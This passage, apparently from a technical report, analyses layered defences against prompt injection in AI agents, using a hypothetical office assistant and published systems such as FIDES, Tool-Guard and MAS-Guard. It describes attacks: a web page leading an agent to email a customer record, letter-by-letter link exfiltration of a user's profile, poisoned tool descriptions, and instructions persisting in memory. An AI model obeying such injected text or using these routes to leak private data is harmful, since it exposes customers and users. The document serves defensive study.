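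Adding a kernel control should help more. In the runs, harness permissions checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. The remaining action was a network message. The network block prevented both of the workload's network actions, so all three controls together might have dealt with every action in the test. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers this way but didn't run such a combination, and the controls could interfere with one another.

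ActPlane is also hard to install for now. It failed to load on two of the three Linux kernel versions tested, and a company can't easily choose the kernel on every employee's laptop. For the office assistant, it would be more practical for the builder to start with harness permissions, which would check requests to the document store and the shell. The builder could then block direct network access from the machine where the shell runs. Programs that the shell starts could still change local files without a further check, so the builder should limit which folders they can write to.

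## How can harm pass when every single result looks clean?

A check can inspect each step, find nothing wrong and still let harm through, because some harms come from how the steps combine. The office assistant may read a customer's record, and it may email a supplier, but it shouldn't follow a web page's suggestion to email the record to a supplier. To enforce that rule, a check has to trace where the recipient's address came from, and neither the record nor the email shows this.

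### Two runs with the same tool calls

Suppose a supplier called Brightwell delivers goods to the company's customers, and its orders address is on the email server's approved list. Brightwell's web page gives that address and asks readers to send customer delivery details there. Two employees use the assistant on different days:

- The first asks it to look up Brightwell's delivery times and then email Dana Reyes's customer record to Brightwell's orders address, which she types out.
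- The second asks only for Brightwell's delivery times and the date on which Dana Reyes's contract ends. The model reads the sentence on the page, takes it as part of the job and emails the record to Brightwell.

In both runs, the assistant fetches the same page, reads the same record and sends the same email. The employee in the first run asked for that email, but in the second run the email leaks private data.

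A check without memory gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same item. If it blocks the email, the first employee can't do her work, and if it allows the email, the second run leaks the record. The email server's guard has this problem because it receives only the email. The gateway's screen covers several tools but has the same problem because it checks each result separately.

A better detector wouldn't help, because the difference between harmful and harmless cases isn't in any single result. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Any fixed set of information available before an action has a best possible trade-off between false blocks and misses, which no combination of checks using only that information can beat.

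Telling the two runs apart requires both the history and the employee's request. A gateway that recorded every call and result would have the same history for both runs, because the request never passes through it. It could block all emails containing customer data once the assistant has read an outside web page, but that would stop the first employee as well.

*From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026), a paper on Android agents, separates four questions that are easy to confuse: where content came from, whether a value in a tool call came from the user, whether the user approved this particular action and recipient, and whether the approved object is still the same when the action runs. Dana Reyes's record comes from a good source in both runs, but the second email is wrong because nobody asked for it.

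### Rules that need a history

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that many of the violations companies care about, such as data leaks, depend on the sequence of an agent's actions. Access control can block an agent from using email altogether, but an agent allowed to both read a database and send email can leak data. A content filter can detect a social security number in an email, but not that the agent read confidential deal data beforehand.

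The paper proposes a check that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed next step would break a rule, based on the agent's identity, the steps so far and the state of the wider organisation. The paper makes a good case that some rules need such a check, but it reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well one would work.

Ordinary business rules can also depend on past actions. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of refunds, where the right decision depends on the customer's recent refunds and on whether the company has already reimbursed the order. When several agents work at once, two of them could look up the same order, find no refund and each pay one. To prevent that, the system has to ensure that the decision is still valid when the refund is paid.

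Ray also works out which rules a check can enforce before each action. They are the rules whose violations each happen at a definite step that the check can detect from the actions so far. A daily cap on payments to each recipient qualifies, because the check can keep a running total. So does "Send nothing after the user revokes access." "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" doesn't, because the check has to allow or block the payment before there is any way to tell whether a confirmation will follow.

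The rule about Dana Reyes's record could qualify, provided the check has reliable information about what prompted the email. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), most guardrails in production keep no history and judge each call separately. Some safety tests do the same. *Mind the GAP* (2026) scores individual calls and acknowledges that this leaves out harmful combinations, such as when a model queries a patient list and a medication database separately and then combines the answers into restricted information.

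Giving an existing detector the whole history isn't an easy fix. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that guard models, which developers mostly train on single messages, perform poorly on complete runs. Newer designs such as Kachuee, Htut and colleagues' *MAS-Guard* (2026) give the guard earlier events as well as the current one, but the guard still has to identify which earlier event matters.

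### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has a simple test for risky combinations of tools. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

The office assistant can read private data in the customer database, document store and inbox. It also reads web pages and emails, which strangers can write, and it can send information out by email, through the shell or inside a web address it fetches. The email plugin has all three abilities by itself, although its approved-recipient rule limits where the data can go. Willison found the same combination in GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public posts from strangers, access private code and publish changes.

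A builder can apply this test to a list of plugins before the agent runs, without any detector. But the test is about what an agent could do, so it gives the same answer for both Brightwell runs. It would also rule out many useful assistants. And because it covers only theft, it can miss an injected instruction to delete customer records, which doesn't require a way to send anything out.

Willison advises removing one of the three, usually the ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does roughly this by limiting outbound network requests. Injected text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong, but there are fewer ways for it to send data to an attacker.

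Limits on outbound requests can themselves fail over a sequence of steps. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's web fetch tool. The tool opened only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on a page it had already fetched. Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The rules permitted each link, but together the links spelled out the user's name. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

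Models now resist injected instructions much better than when Willison wrote his warning. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could stop a software package whose setup instructions include running a second, malicious package. That attack, like the Brightwell page, would be hard to catch because the instruction looks like an ordinary part of the work.

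### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control deals with sequences by attaching labels to data and checking the labels before each action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. It uses two labels:

- A secrecy label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Di may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both.
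- A trust label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A combination is untrusted if any part of it is.

It is hard to trace which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so FIDES cautiously gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt.

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules that FIDES can enforce before a tool call, neither of which depends on recognising hostile text. The first allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if the request and its arguments are trusted. The second allows data to go out only if every recipient has permission to read it.

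In the Brightwell example, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Brightwell's web page | Anyone | No |
| Dana Reyes's record | Sales staff and Brightwell | Yes |
| All three combined | Sales staff and Brightwell | No |

If the model reads all three, an email to Brightwell passes the secrecy rule but fails the trust rule. That stops the leak in the second run, but it also stops the email that the first employee asked for, because the model has read the same untrusted page. Labels alone therefore do no better here than the gateway's blunt rule.

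FIDES gets around this by keeping untrusted text away from the main model:

1. The web fetcher returns the page. FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name, so the model's context remains trusted.
2. The main model asks a separate, isolated model to extract the delivery times. The isolated model has no tools, so a hostile line on the page could corrupt its answer but couldn't make it send anything. FIDES stores the answer in another untrusted variable.
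3. The main model reads Dana Reyes's record, which is trusted.
4. In the first run, the main model requests an email to the address the employee typed. The request and the recipient are both trusted, so FIDES allows it.
5. In the second run, the main model never reads the sentence about delivery details and has no reason to send an email. If it opened the variable with the page's text, its context would become untrusted and FIDES would refuse the email.

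A builder can also set rules for individual arguments, such as allowing an email's text, but not its recipient, to come from an untrusted page. The secrecy rule should help against Paul's attack too, because any link the model chose after reading the user's private details would carry their secrecy label, and FIDES could refuse to send it to an outside site.

Some tasks require the main model to learn something from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can have an isolated model read the text and restrict its answer to yes or no, which the main model can then read. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, but a single yes or no can't contain an instruction.

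### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that Liu used. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced that to 21 with its rules switched off and to zero with them on.

The rules also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so hiding text in variables mainly made the agent more useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

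| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with the same rules. But FIDES did much worse than an ordinary agent without rules, with the simple average of the four columns falling from about 84% to 50%.

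Better models should recover some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 handled the variables better. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But part of the loss comes from the rules. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule is meant to prevent.

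The perfect security score also excludes three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful but the researchers discounted after inspection. Their reasons for such corrections are that the rules had blocked the call, the rules permitted the action, or the attack had only altered some text. They had also marked every field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted. A company labelling its own data won't have a list of the fields that attackers will use. It could easily mark a field like the seller-written product names in Liu's simulated shop as trusted, and one such error could let an attack through.

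*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a task that such systems can't complete safely. A user asks an agent to send $100 to Whole Foods Market using the correct account number, which appears only on an untrusted page. The protected agent fails because it has no trusted information to check the number against, while an ordinary agent makes the payment. The office assistant would have the same problem if an employee told it to use "the address on their website".

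In that case, the harness could show the employee the address, say that it came from Brightwell's page and ask whether to use it. This prompt would be more informative than most, but people who approve nearly every prompt might approve this one too. Existing methods of tracking information flow also slow agents down substantially, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

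A test by the developers of a rival system, NeuroTaint, was less favourable to FIDES. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a system had to detect whether outside data influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while their FIDES-style baseline scored 0.522.

In one of NeuroTaint's examples, the FIDES baseline misses a poisoned search result that changes which tool the agent calls. But as Costa and colleagues describe FIDES, any call the model makes after reading an untrusted result is itself untrusted, so the baseline seems to leave out an important part of the design. NeuroTaint also works on logs after a run has finished, so it could help an investigation but couldn't have stopped the email to Brightwell.

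### CaMeL and rules for single arguments

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is another design that tracks information. According to Costa and colleagues, it plans in code and uses ideas similar to FIDES's isolated model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that CaMeL separates control flow, which determines the steps an agent takes, from data flow, which carries values between those steps. In the office assistant, Brightwell's page could then supply a delivery time but couldn't add an email to the plan.

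Later systems apply rules to individual arguments. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes one called PACT, under which a web page may supply the text of an email but never its recipient. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, FORGE, which can require an argument to come from the user's request, a record the operator maintains or another trusted source. FORGE treats the user's consent to the action as a separate question.

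That separation matters in the Brightwell example. Suppose the page asks for customer details without giving an address, and the model finds Brightwell's address in the company's own database. The address comes from a trusted source, but the employee still didn't ask the model to send an email.

Source labels also fail when an attacker gets into the trusted source. *Standing, Not Truth* considers a programmer who asks an agent to add a software package without naming one, so the agent has to choose from a catalogue. If an attacker has published a package there, its name carries the correct label for that catalogue and passes the check. Requiring the programmer to supply the name would block the attack, but would also block the task.

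### When one tool's description steers another

FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. "Line jumping" attacks show that this is a large assumption when plugins come from many authors. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking assistant. The description of an account backup tool contains an instruction to email the account details to an outside address before any transfer. When the user asks for a transfer, the model uses the genuine email tool to send the details. It never calls the backup tool, so a guard inside that tool doesn't run and a screen on results has nothing from it to inspect.

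Shi and colleagues' defence, Tool-Guard, plans with separate groups of tools so that a description in one group can't influence the choice of a tool in the other:

1. All the tools start in one group, and the model proposes a call.
2. Before the call runs, a language model makes two checks. One compares the call with the user's request and the approved steps so far. The other looks for arguments, such as an unfamiliar address, that came from neither the user nor an earlier result. Neither check reads the tool descriptions.
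3. If the call fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a second group. In the banking example, this is the email tool, which is itself harmless.
4. The model then plans twice, once with each group's descriptions. With the email tool, it no longer reads the backup tool's description and has no reason to send the account details. The email tool remains available if the task needs it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, the basic attack succeeded in 10.31% of cases without a defence and in none with Tool-Guard. The most successful adaptive attack, which repeatedly rewrote the description to get past the checks, succeeded in 15.45% of cases without Tool-Guard and 2.06% with it. Shi and colleagues tested models that are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

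The researchers also removed parts of Tool-Guard to find out what each one did. When they kept the checks but removed the separate groups, the attack success rate stayed at 2.06%, while the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 58.76% to 26.80%. The checks therefore stopped the attacks, and the grouping let the agent keep working afterwards. On GPT-4o mini, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

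A poisoned description can still influence the other tools in its group. Tool-Guard can also group whole MCP servers, which would keep one firm's descriptions away from another firm's tools. In the office assistant, this could separate the web fetcher from the email plugin, but only after a suspicious call had failed the checks.

### Summaries and stored memories

A sub-agent can obscure where information came from. If the office assistant asks a research sub-agent to read Brightwell's page, the sub-agent's report might say that "customer delivery details should go to the orders address". To the office assistant, text from the page now looks like a colleague's advice, which gives it the unearned authority that Anthropic warns about.

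A harness can avoid this by giving the report the combined label of everything the sub-agent read. The report on Brightwell would then be labeled untrusted, however sensible it sounded. Asking the sub-agent for a narrow answer, such as a number of days, also leaves less room for an instruction to pass through.

Agents that work together can break a rule even if each keeps to its own permissions. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep advisory and trading information separate. An advisory agent reads restricted information about a pending deal, then gives a trading agent a task. The trading agent's answer may contain related information, which would leave the advisory agent holding both. Detecting this requires a record of both agents' steps.

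Memory can separate a cause from its effect by days. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast in memory, and a later session copies it into a report. If the harness keeps labels only while a session is running, the later session receives the forecast with no sign of where it came from. The harness has to save the label with the forecast and restore both.

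Injected instructions can persist in the same way. Anthropic lists several places they could survive, including product memory, project instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. An agent may reload such text every time it starts. Anthropic expects classifiers that scan this material at startup to become more common. These classifiers should catch obvious attacks, but a note that Brightwell needs customer delivery details could easily pass for company procedure. If a saved label showed that the note came from a web page, the harness could use that label as grounds for not acting on the note.

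### Where the information is available

The attack on Cowork showed that an approved destination can still be unsafe if it also accepts data on an attacker's behalf. Anthropic now suggests treating approval of an address as permission to use every function available there. The company had to put its fix where the origin of each request was known.

For the office assistant, the necessary information is spread over several places. The database server can label a customer's record with who may read it. The harness can mark web pages as untrusted, and it is the only component with both the employee's request and the results from all five plugins, so it is the natural place to combine the labels and test each call. The gateway could label results from the remote plugins, but results from the document store and the shell never pass through it. Until the builder finds another way to label these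 results, the harness should treat them as untrusted and limit who may receive them.

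## Do two layers catch more than one, and by how much?

Two layers usually catch more attacks than one, but the gain depends on how many of the attacks missed by the first layer are caught by the second. In tests of MAS-Guard, 7.8% of attacks succeeded with its better layer alone and 4.8% with both. No published experiment seems to have combined guards inside tool servers with a screen over all results, so the gain for an agent like the office assistant can only be estimated for now.

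### Misses that overlap

Suppose two checks, A and B, both inspect an attack, and either can stop it. The attack gets through only if both miss it:

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses what A missed

If two checks, A and B, each miss 20% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, B misses 20% of what A missed, and 4% of attacks get through both. If B misses half of what A missed, 10% get through. At worst, B misses everything A missed, and adding it doesn't help. B could also catch everything A missed, so that no attack gets through, even though B still misses 20% of all attacks.

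Mistakes overlap when the same attacks are hard for both checks, which can happen even if the checks work in completely different ways. Suppose attackers plant 100 hidden instructions telling the office assistant to email customer records. Eighty are crude and give a stranger's address. The other 20 resemble the Brightwell page, with ordinary wording and the address of an approved supplier.

- The email server's guard stops all 80 crude attacks and none of the others, so it misses 20%.
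- The gateway's screen misses 10 of the crude attacks and 18 of the others, so it misses 28%.

The two layers together let through 18% of attacks, because the guard misses 18 of the 28 that get past the screen. Multiplying their separate miss rates would suggest only 5.6%. Although one check is a list and the other is a language model, a polite request that names an approved supplier gets past both. An attacker who knew about the list would send more requests of that kind.

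The formula also assumes that both checks receive the attack. A hostile contract in the document store never passes through the gateway, so for that contract the screen's miss rate is 100%.

False alarms accumulate too. If either check can block an item and each wrongly flags 1% of clean items, together they flag 1.99%, assuming independent errors. With ten such checks, the figure is 9.6%. Overlap reduces this problem, since two checks that always raise the same false alarms interrupt no more work than one. Because clean results far outnumber hostile ones, a second check can nearly double the interruptions while catching only a few more hostile results.

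A builder could instead require both checks to agree before blocking. If their errors are independent, false alarms would fall to 0.01%, but the pair would miss 36% of attacks instead of 4%. That could suit a low-risk tool, but it would be a poor choice for one that sends email.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers encountered the problem of overlapping mistakes in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that writing N versions costs about N times as much as one. The expense makes sense only if the versions rarely make the same mistake.

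Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

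Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of those tests.

The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities.

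Knight and Leveson's result means that a calculation that assumes independent failures can overstate how reliable the combined system is. They caution that they tested only one application and that the result doesn't make N-version programming useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

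The same caution applies to guards written by different people. Ten people who each write a rule against dangerous SQL may all forget the same unusual statement. The problem is probably worse in security, since Knight and Leveson's tests were random, while an attacker can look for inputs that get past every check. With a language model, a builder could produce a second version of a guard in minutes, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification. But there is little reason to expect the second guard to miss different inputs from the first.

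It is also hard to prove that two good checks are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence for extremely reliable programs. The difficulty begins at much lower levels of reliability. In a test with 500 attacks, a screen that misses 20% leaves 100 attacks for measuring the second check, while a screen that misses 1% leaves only five.

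### One guardrail at three points

AWS's sample code for its Strands toolkit checks text at three points, but the checks are much alike. All three hooks pass their text to the same function, which sends it to the same Bedrock guardrail. They differ only in that the hook for results applies the guardrail's output policies, while the other two apply its input policies.

An extra checkpoint helps most when it examines different evidence from the first. Suppose this guardrail misses a hidden instruction on a web page. If the agent copies the instruction into a message to another agent, the guardrail will check the same words and probably miss them again. But if the agent obeys the instruction and writes an email containing customer records, the hook on arguments will inspect new text, and a rule against personal data could catch it.

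AWS also suggests using lighter checks on tool arguments, such as text patterns, fixed formats and lists of allowed values, alongside the guardrail. It recommends this mix for speed, but the two kinds of check should also share fewer misses, because wording that misleads a language model has no effect on a fixed list.

### How MAS-Guard combines two layers

MAS-Guard is a useful test case because Kachuee and colleagues at Oracle AI measured each layer separately and then both together. It protects applications that use one or more agents, such as one that queries a database and another that sends notifications.

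The local layer hooks into each agent's loop and has three detectors, all of which use the language model Gemma 4. The first looks for injected instructions in the user's message, and the second looks for them in tool results. The third checks whether a proposed tool call fits what the user wants, skipping tools that the builder has marked as read-only.

The system layer checks messages as they pass between users, agents and tools. The application's owner writes a "charter" for each agent, which describes its job, what it may send and receive, and what it may do. Some of the layer's checks are fixed rules, which could, for instance, stop the database agent from contacting the email service directly. Others use a model to judge content, for example to decide whether a notification is going to someone the user didn't authorize.

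After each check, MAS-Guard can allow the event, give the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, ask the user for confirmation, or block the event. When checks disagree, MAS-Guard applies the strictest decision, so an alarm from either layer can stop the work, even if it is a false alarm. In one harmless test case, the system layer blocked a request for documents because it judged that the agent was collecting too much, although the request contained only permitted fields.

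The experiments had no simulated user to approve actions, so asking for confirmation had the same effect as blocking. Real users would approve some of these actions, including harmful ones if they approve as readily as Claude Code's users do. The test setup also let events through if the system layer's checks took longer than 45 seconds.

Kachuee and colleagues ran 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks from six benchmarks, using three models as the agent. Overall attack success fell from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6-Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. The table compares MAS-Guard with five of the eight other defences, using GPT-5.6-Terra. Usefulness is the average score on harmless tasks.

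| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| MAS-Guard | Combines both layers | 4.8% | 48.4% |
| FIDES | Keeps untrusted text from the main model | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Delimiter | Marks untrusted text as data | 9.0% | 45.1% |
| ToolSafe | Judges user requests and tool calls | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| AgentDoG | Judges the run so far | 13.0% | 25.5% |
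| LlamaFirewall | Scans for injections, straying agents and unsafe code | 22.1% | 48.5% |

Kachuee and colleagues count a defence as preserving usefulness if its score is at least 47.9%, the lower end of the margin of error for the unguarded agent's score. MAS-Guard passes this test with all three models. LlamaFirewall also passes with GPT-5.6-Terra but stops far fewer attacks.

MAS-Guard had some advantages in this comparison. Its developers ran the test and adapted the rival defences. An AI model wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, but not from the test cases. For AgentLeak, a benchmark about private data, the charters also listed what each task was and wasn't allowed to disclose. A real company would rarely have rules that precise for every request. The attacks came mostly from existing benchmarks, and the paper describes none designed to get past MAS-Guard.

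Results varied widely between benchmarks. FIDES let through no attacks on AgentLeak and only 1.2% on ACIArena, where hostile instructions spread between agents, but it let through 39.3% on ASB, which includes attacks in the user's own message. MAS-Guard's local layer did worse than FIDES on ACIArena, letting through 23.8%, and better on ASB, letting through 15.0%. The two might work well together, but combining them could greatly reduce usefulness, and the researchers didn't test that pair.

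### Testing MAS-Guard's layers for independence

The published figures allow a rough test of whether the two layers miss attacks independently, which Kachuee and colleagues didn't do. With GPT-5.6-Terra, overall attack success was 27.1% without protection, 7.8% with the local layer and 22.0% with the system layer. The local layer therefore let through about 29% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the system layer about 81%. If their misses were independent, about 23% of those attacks would get past both layers, for an overall success rate of about 6.3%. The measured rate with both layers was 4.8%, so the pair seems to stop more attacks than independent layers would.

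The next table repeats the calculation for each benchmark. The predictions are not from the paper. All figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Benchmark | Attacks | No guard | Local layer | System layer | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 1,000 | 24.0 | 23.8 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.0 ± 2.1 |
| AgentLeak | 666 | 23.1 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 ± 1.9 |
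| ASB | 1,270 | 44.6 | 15.0 | 38.9 | 13.1 | 13.2 ± 2.0 |
| OmniLeak | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.4 |
| OverThink | 2,324 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| TAMAS | 355 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 ± 2.2 |
| All together | 6,615 | 27.1 | 7.8 | 22.0 | 6.3 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |

No single benchmark shows the two layers together doing clearly better than they would if their misses were independent. The apparent advantage comes from pooling benchmarks on which different layers work. Suppose there are two types of attack, with 100 attacks of each. One layer stops every attack of the first type and none of the second, and the other layer does the opposite. Each layer misses half of the attacks, so if their misses were independent, 25% would get past both, but none do.

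OverThink has much the same effect here. Its attacks plant puzzles in documents to make a model waste time on reasoning. The local layer stopped all of them, while the system layer stopped none because the researchers gave it no rules for that benchmark. OverThink supplies more than a third of the attacks, so the system layer looks weak overall, even though its misses there did no harm once the local layer was on. Without OverThink, almost all of the advantage disappears, with a pooled prediction of 7.9% and a measured figure of 7.5%.

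Pooling attacks can also hide overlap between the checks. If 100 attacks are easy for both checks and 100 are hard for both, each check again misses half, but half of the attacks get past both. A single miss rate is therefore of little use unless the attacks are of roughly one kind. Even one benchmark can mix several kinds. One type of attack in ASB succeeded 17.0% of the time with the local layer and 63.2% of the time with only the system layer's model-based checks.

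AgentLeak provides the best evidence that the two layers tend to miss the same attacks. If their misses were independent, 2.2% of attacks, or about 15, would have succeeded, but about 33 did. That gap is only a little larger than the combined margins of error, which are wide because few attacks succeeded. The local layer worked fairly well by itself but added nothing to the system layer. In a variant of MAS-Guard without the fixed rules, more attacks also succeeded than predicted (4.4% against 2.5%), but that gap is within the margins of error. Some of AgentLeak's leaks are probably hard for both layers to recognise, but this one experiment isn't enough to confirm it.

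On ASB, the predicted attack success rate of 13.1% nearly matches the measured 13.2%, but the system layer added little. The local layer had already cut attack success to 15.0%, so the system layer lowered it by less than two points, which is within the margin of error.

The system layer's fixed rules also contributed little, cutting overall attack success from 27.1% to 26.4% when used alone. Kachuee and colleagues explain that many of the attacks used permitted routes and ordinary tools. Rules like the office assistant's approved-recipient list are still worth considering, because they can stop an entire kind of theft. Such a rule would appear very effective on a benchmark where most attacks ask the agent to email strangers.

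MAS-Guard is only an analogue for an inline guard paired with a global screen. Its local layer hooks into the agent's loop and doesn't run inside tool servers, so it can't access facts held there, such as the recipient of a saved draft. That layer's detector for tool results is a kind of global screen. The experiment shows that two layers with different information can complement each other, but its percentages don't carry over to the office assistant.

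### When switching off a layer misleads

Kachuee and colleagues measured their layers by turning them on and off. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found that 16 of 19 layered defences against prompt injection were measured the same way. They warn that this method can give badly misleading results when one check receives only the cases that another forwards.

Their example is BARBICAN, an MCP gateway from their own research group. Fast checks handle the clear cases, and a small classifier evaluates the borderline ones. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, the classifier received 7,453, of which only 237 were harmless. The gateway blocks borderline prompts by default, and even when the classifier labels a prompt harmless, other rules usually keep it blocked.

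Switching off the classifier changed a different number of decisions depending on what happened to the borderline prompts:

- If the gateway treated them as allowed until its later rules ran, 674 decisions changed.
- If it left them unresolved, and so mostly blocked, 135 changed.
- If it followed its own procedure for a missing classifier, which treats them as malicious, 12 changed.

The first figure includes hundreds of catches that came from the rule on unresolved prompts, so publishing it alone would overstate the classifier's contribution. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore ran another test, in which they left the classifier in place but replaced its answers with a constant. Always answering "harmless" changed 140 decisions, all for the worse, and always answering "malicious" changed 12, all for the better. The classifier's answers could therefore affect at most 152 decisions, all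 of them on attack prompts.

The classifier's position in the gateway limited its performance. No classifier there could have done better than answering "malicious" every time, and when the researchers tried a much stronger one, the results barely changed.

MAS-Guard is less exposed to this problem because neither layer controls which cases the other receives, and switching one off only removes its verdicts. But many companies will want a fast detector that forwards doubtful results to a slower, more expensive judge. Before paying for the judge, they should replace its answers with a constant and count how many decisions change.

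### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

A direct test would run the same attacks on one agent with guards inside its tool servers, with a screen over all results, and with both. *GatewayBench* (2026) has some of what such a test would need. It runs harmless and malicious tasks through MCP gateways and adds up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to imitate a large company's setup. However, it is designed to evaluate gateways, not to compare them with guards inside servers.

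The closest published comparison is by Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They tested a check before each tool call, a check after it, and both together. The "Minimizer" runs before the call and strips the arguments of any information the user's task doesn't need. The "Sanitizer" runs on every result and removes suspicious instructions before the agent reads them. Both are language models that receive the user's request. The table shows their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o.

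| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 83.02% | 50.01% |
| Minimizer | 18.15% | 70.01% | 50.03% |
| Sanitizer | 0.00% | 74.09% | 69.15% |
| Both | 0.00% | 58.41% | 58.59% |

Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer reduced task completion by nearly 16 percentage points. It couldn't measurably improve security, because the Sanitizer had left nothing for it to catch. The losses from the two guards seem to combine roughly as they would if their false alarms were independent. The agent completed about 84% as many tasks with the Minimizer alone as it did unguarded, and about 89% as many with the Sanitizer alone. Multiplying both figures by the unguarded agent's completion rate predicts that it would complete about 62% of tasks with both guards. The measured 58.41% is close to that, given the margins of error.

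This doesn't show that one layer is enough. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the attacks in existing benchmarks are weak enough for a simple defence to stop easily, so they developed a stronger series. The Brightwell page would be a harder test because its request looks like ordinary business. If the Sanitizer let the request through, the Minimizer could still remove Dana Reyes's details from the email, since the employee's question about delivery times doesn't require sending them to anyone.

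The Minimizer also isn't an inline guard. It has to judge what each call needs, and it sometimes removes information that the task requires. The approved-recipient rule doesn't interfere with emails to approved suppliers, so it should reduce usefulness much less. But it would miss the Brightwell email, which the Minimizer might catch. So the pre-call checks that interrupt least may also leave the most for the screen to catch.

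### A hundred attempts

These percentages are all success rates per attack, so they understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate rose from about 0.1% on one attempt to 5–6% after 100. Those figures measure the model's own resistance, not a screen's, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success against any defence that an attacker can keep testing.

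The table shows the chance that at least one attempt gets through, if every attempt has the same chance and they are independent.

| Missed per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

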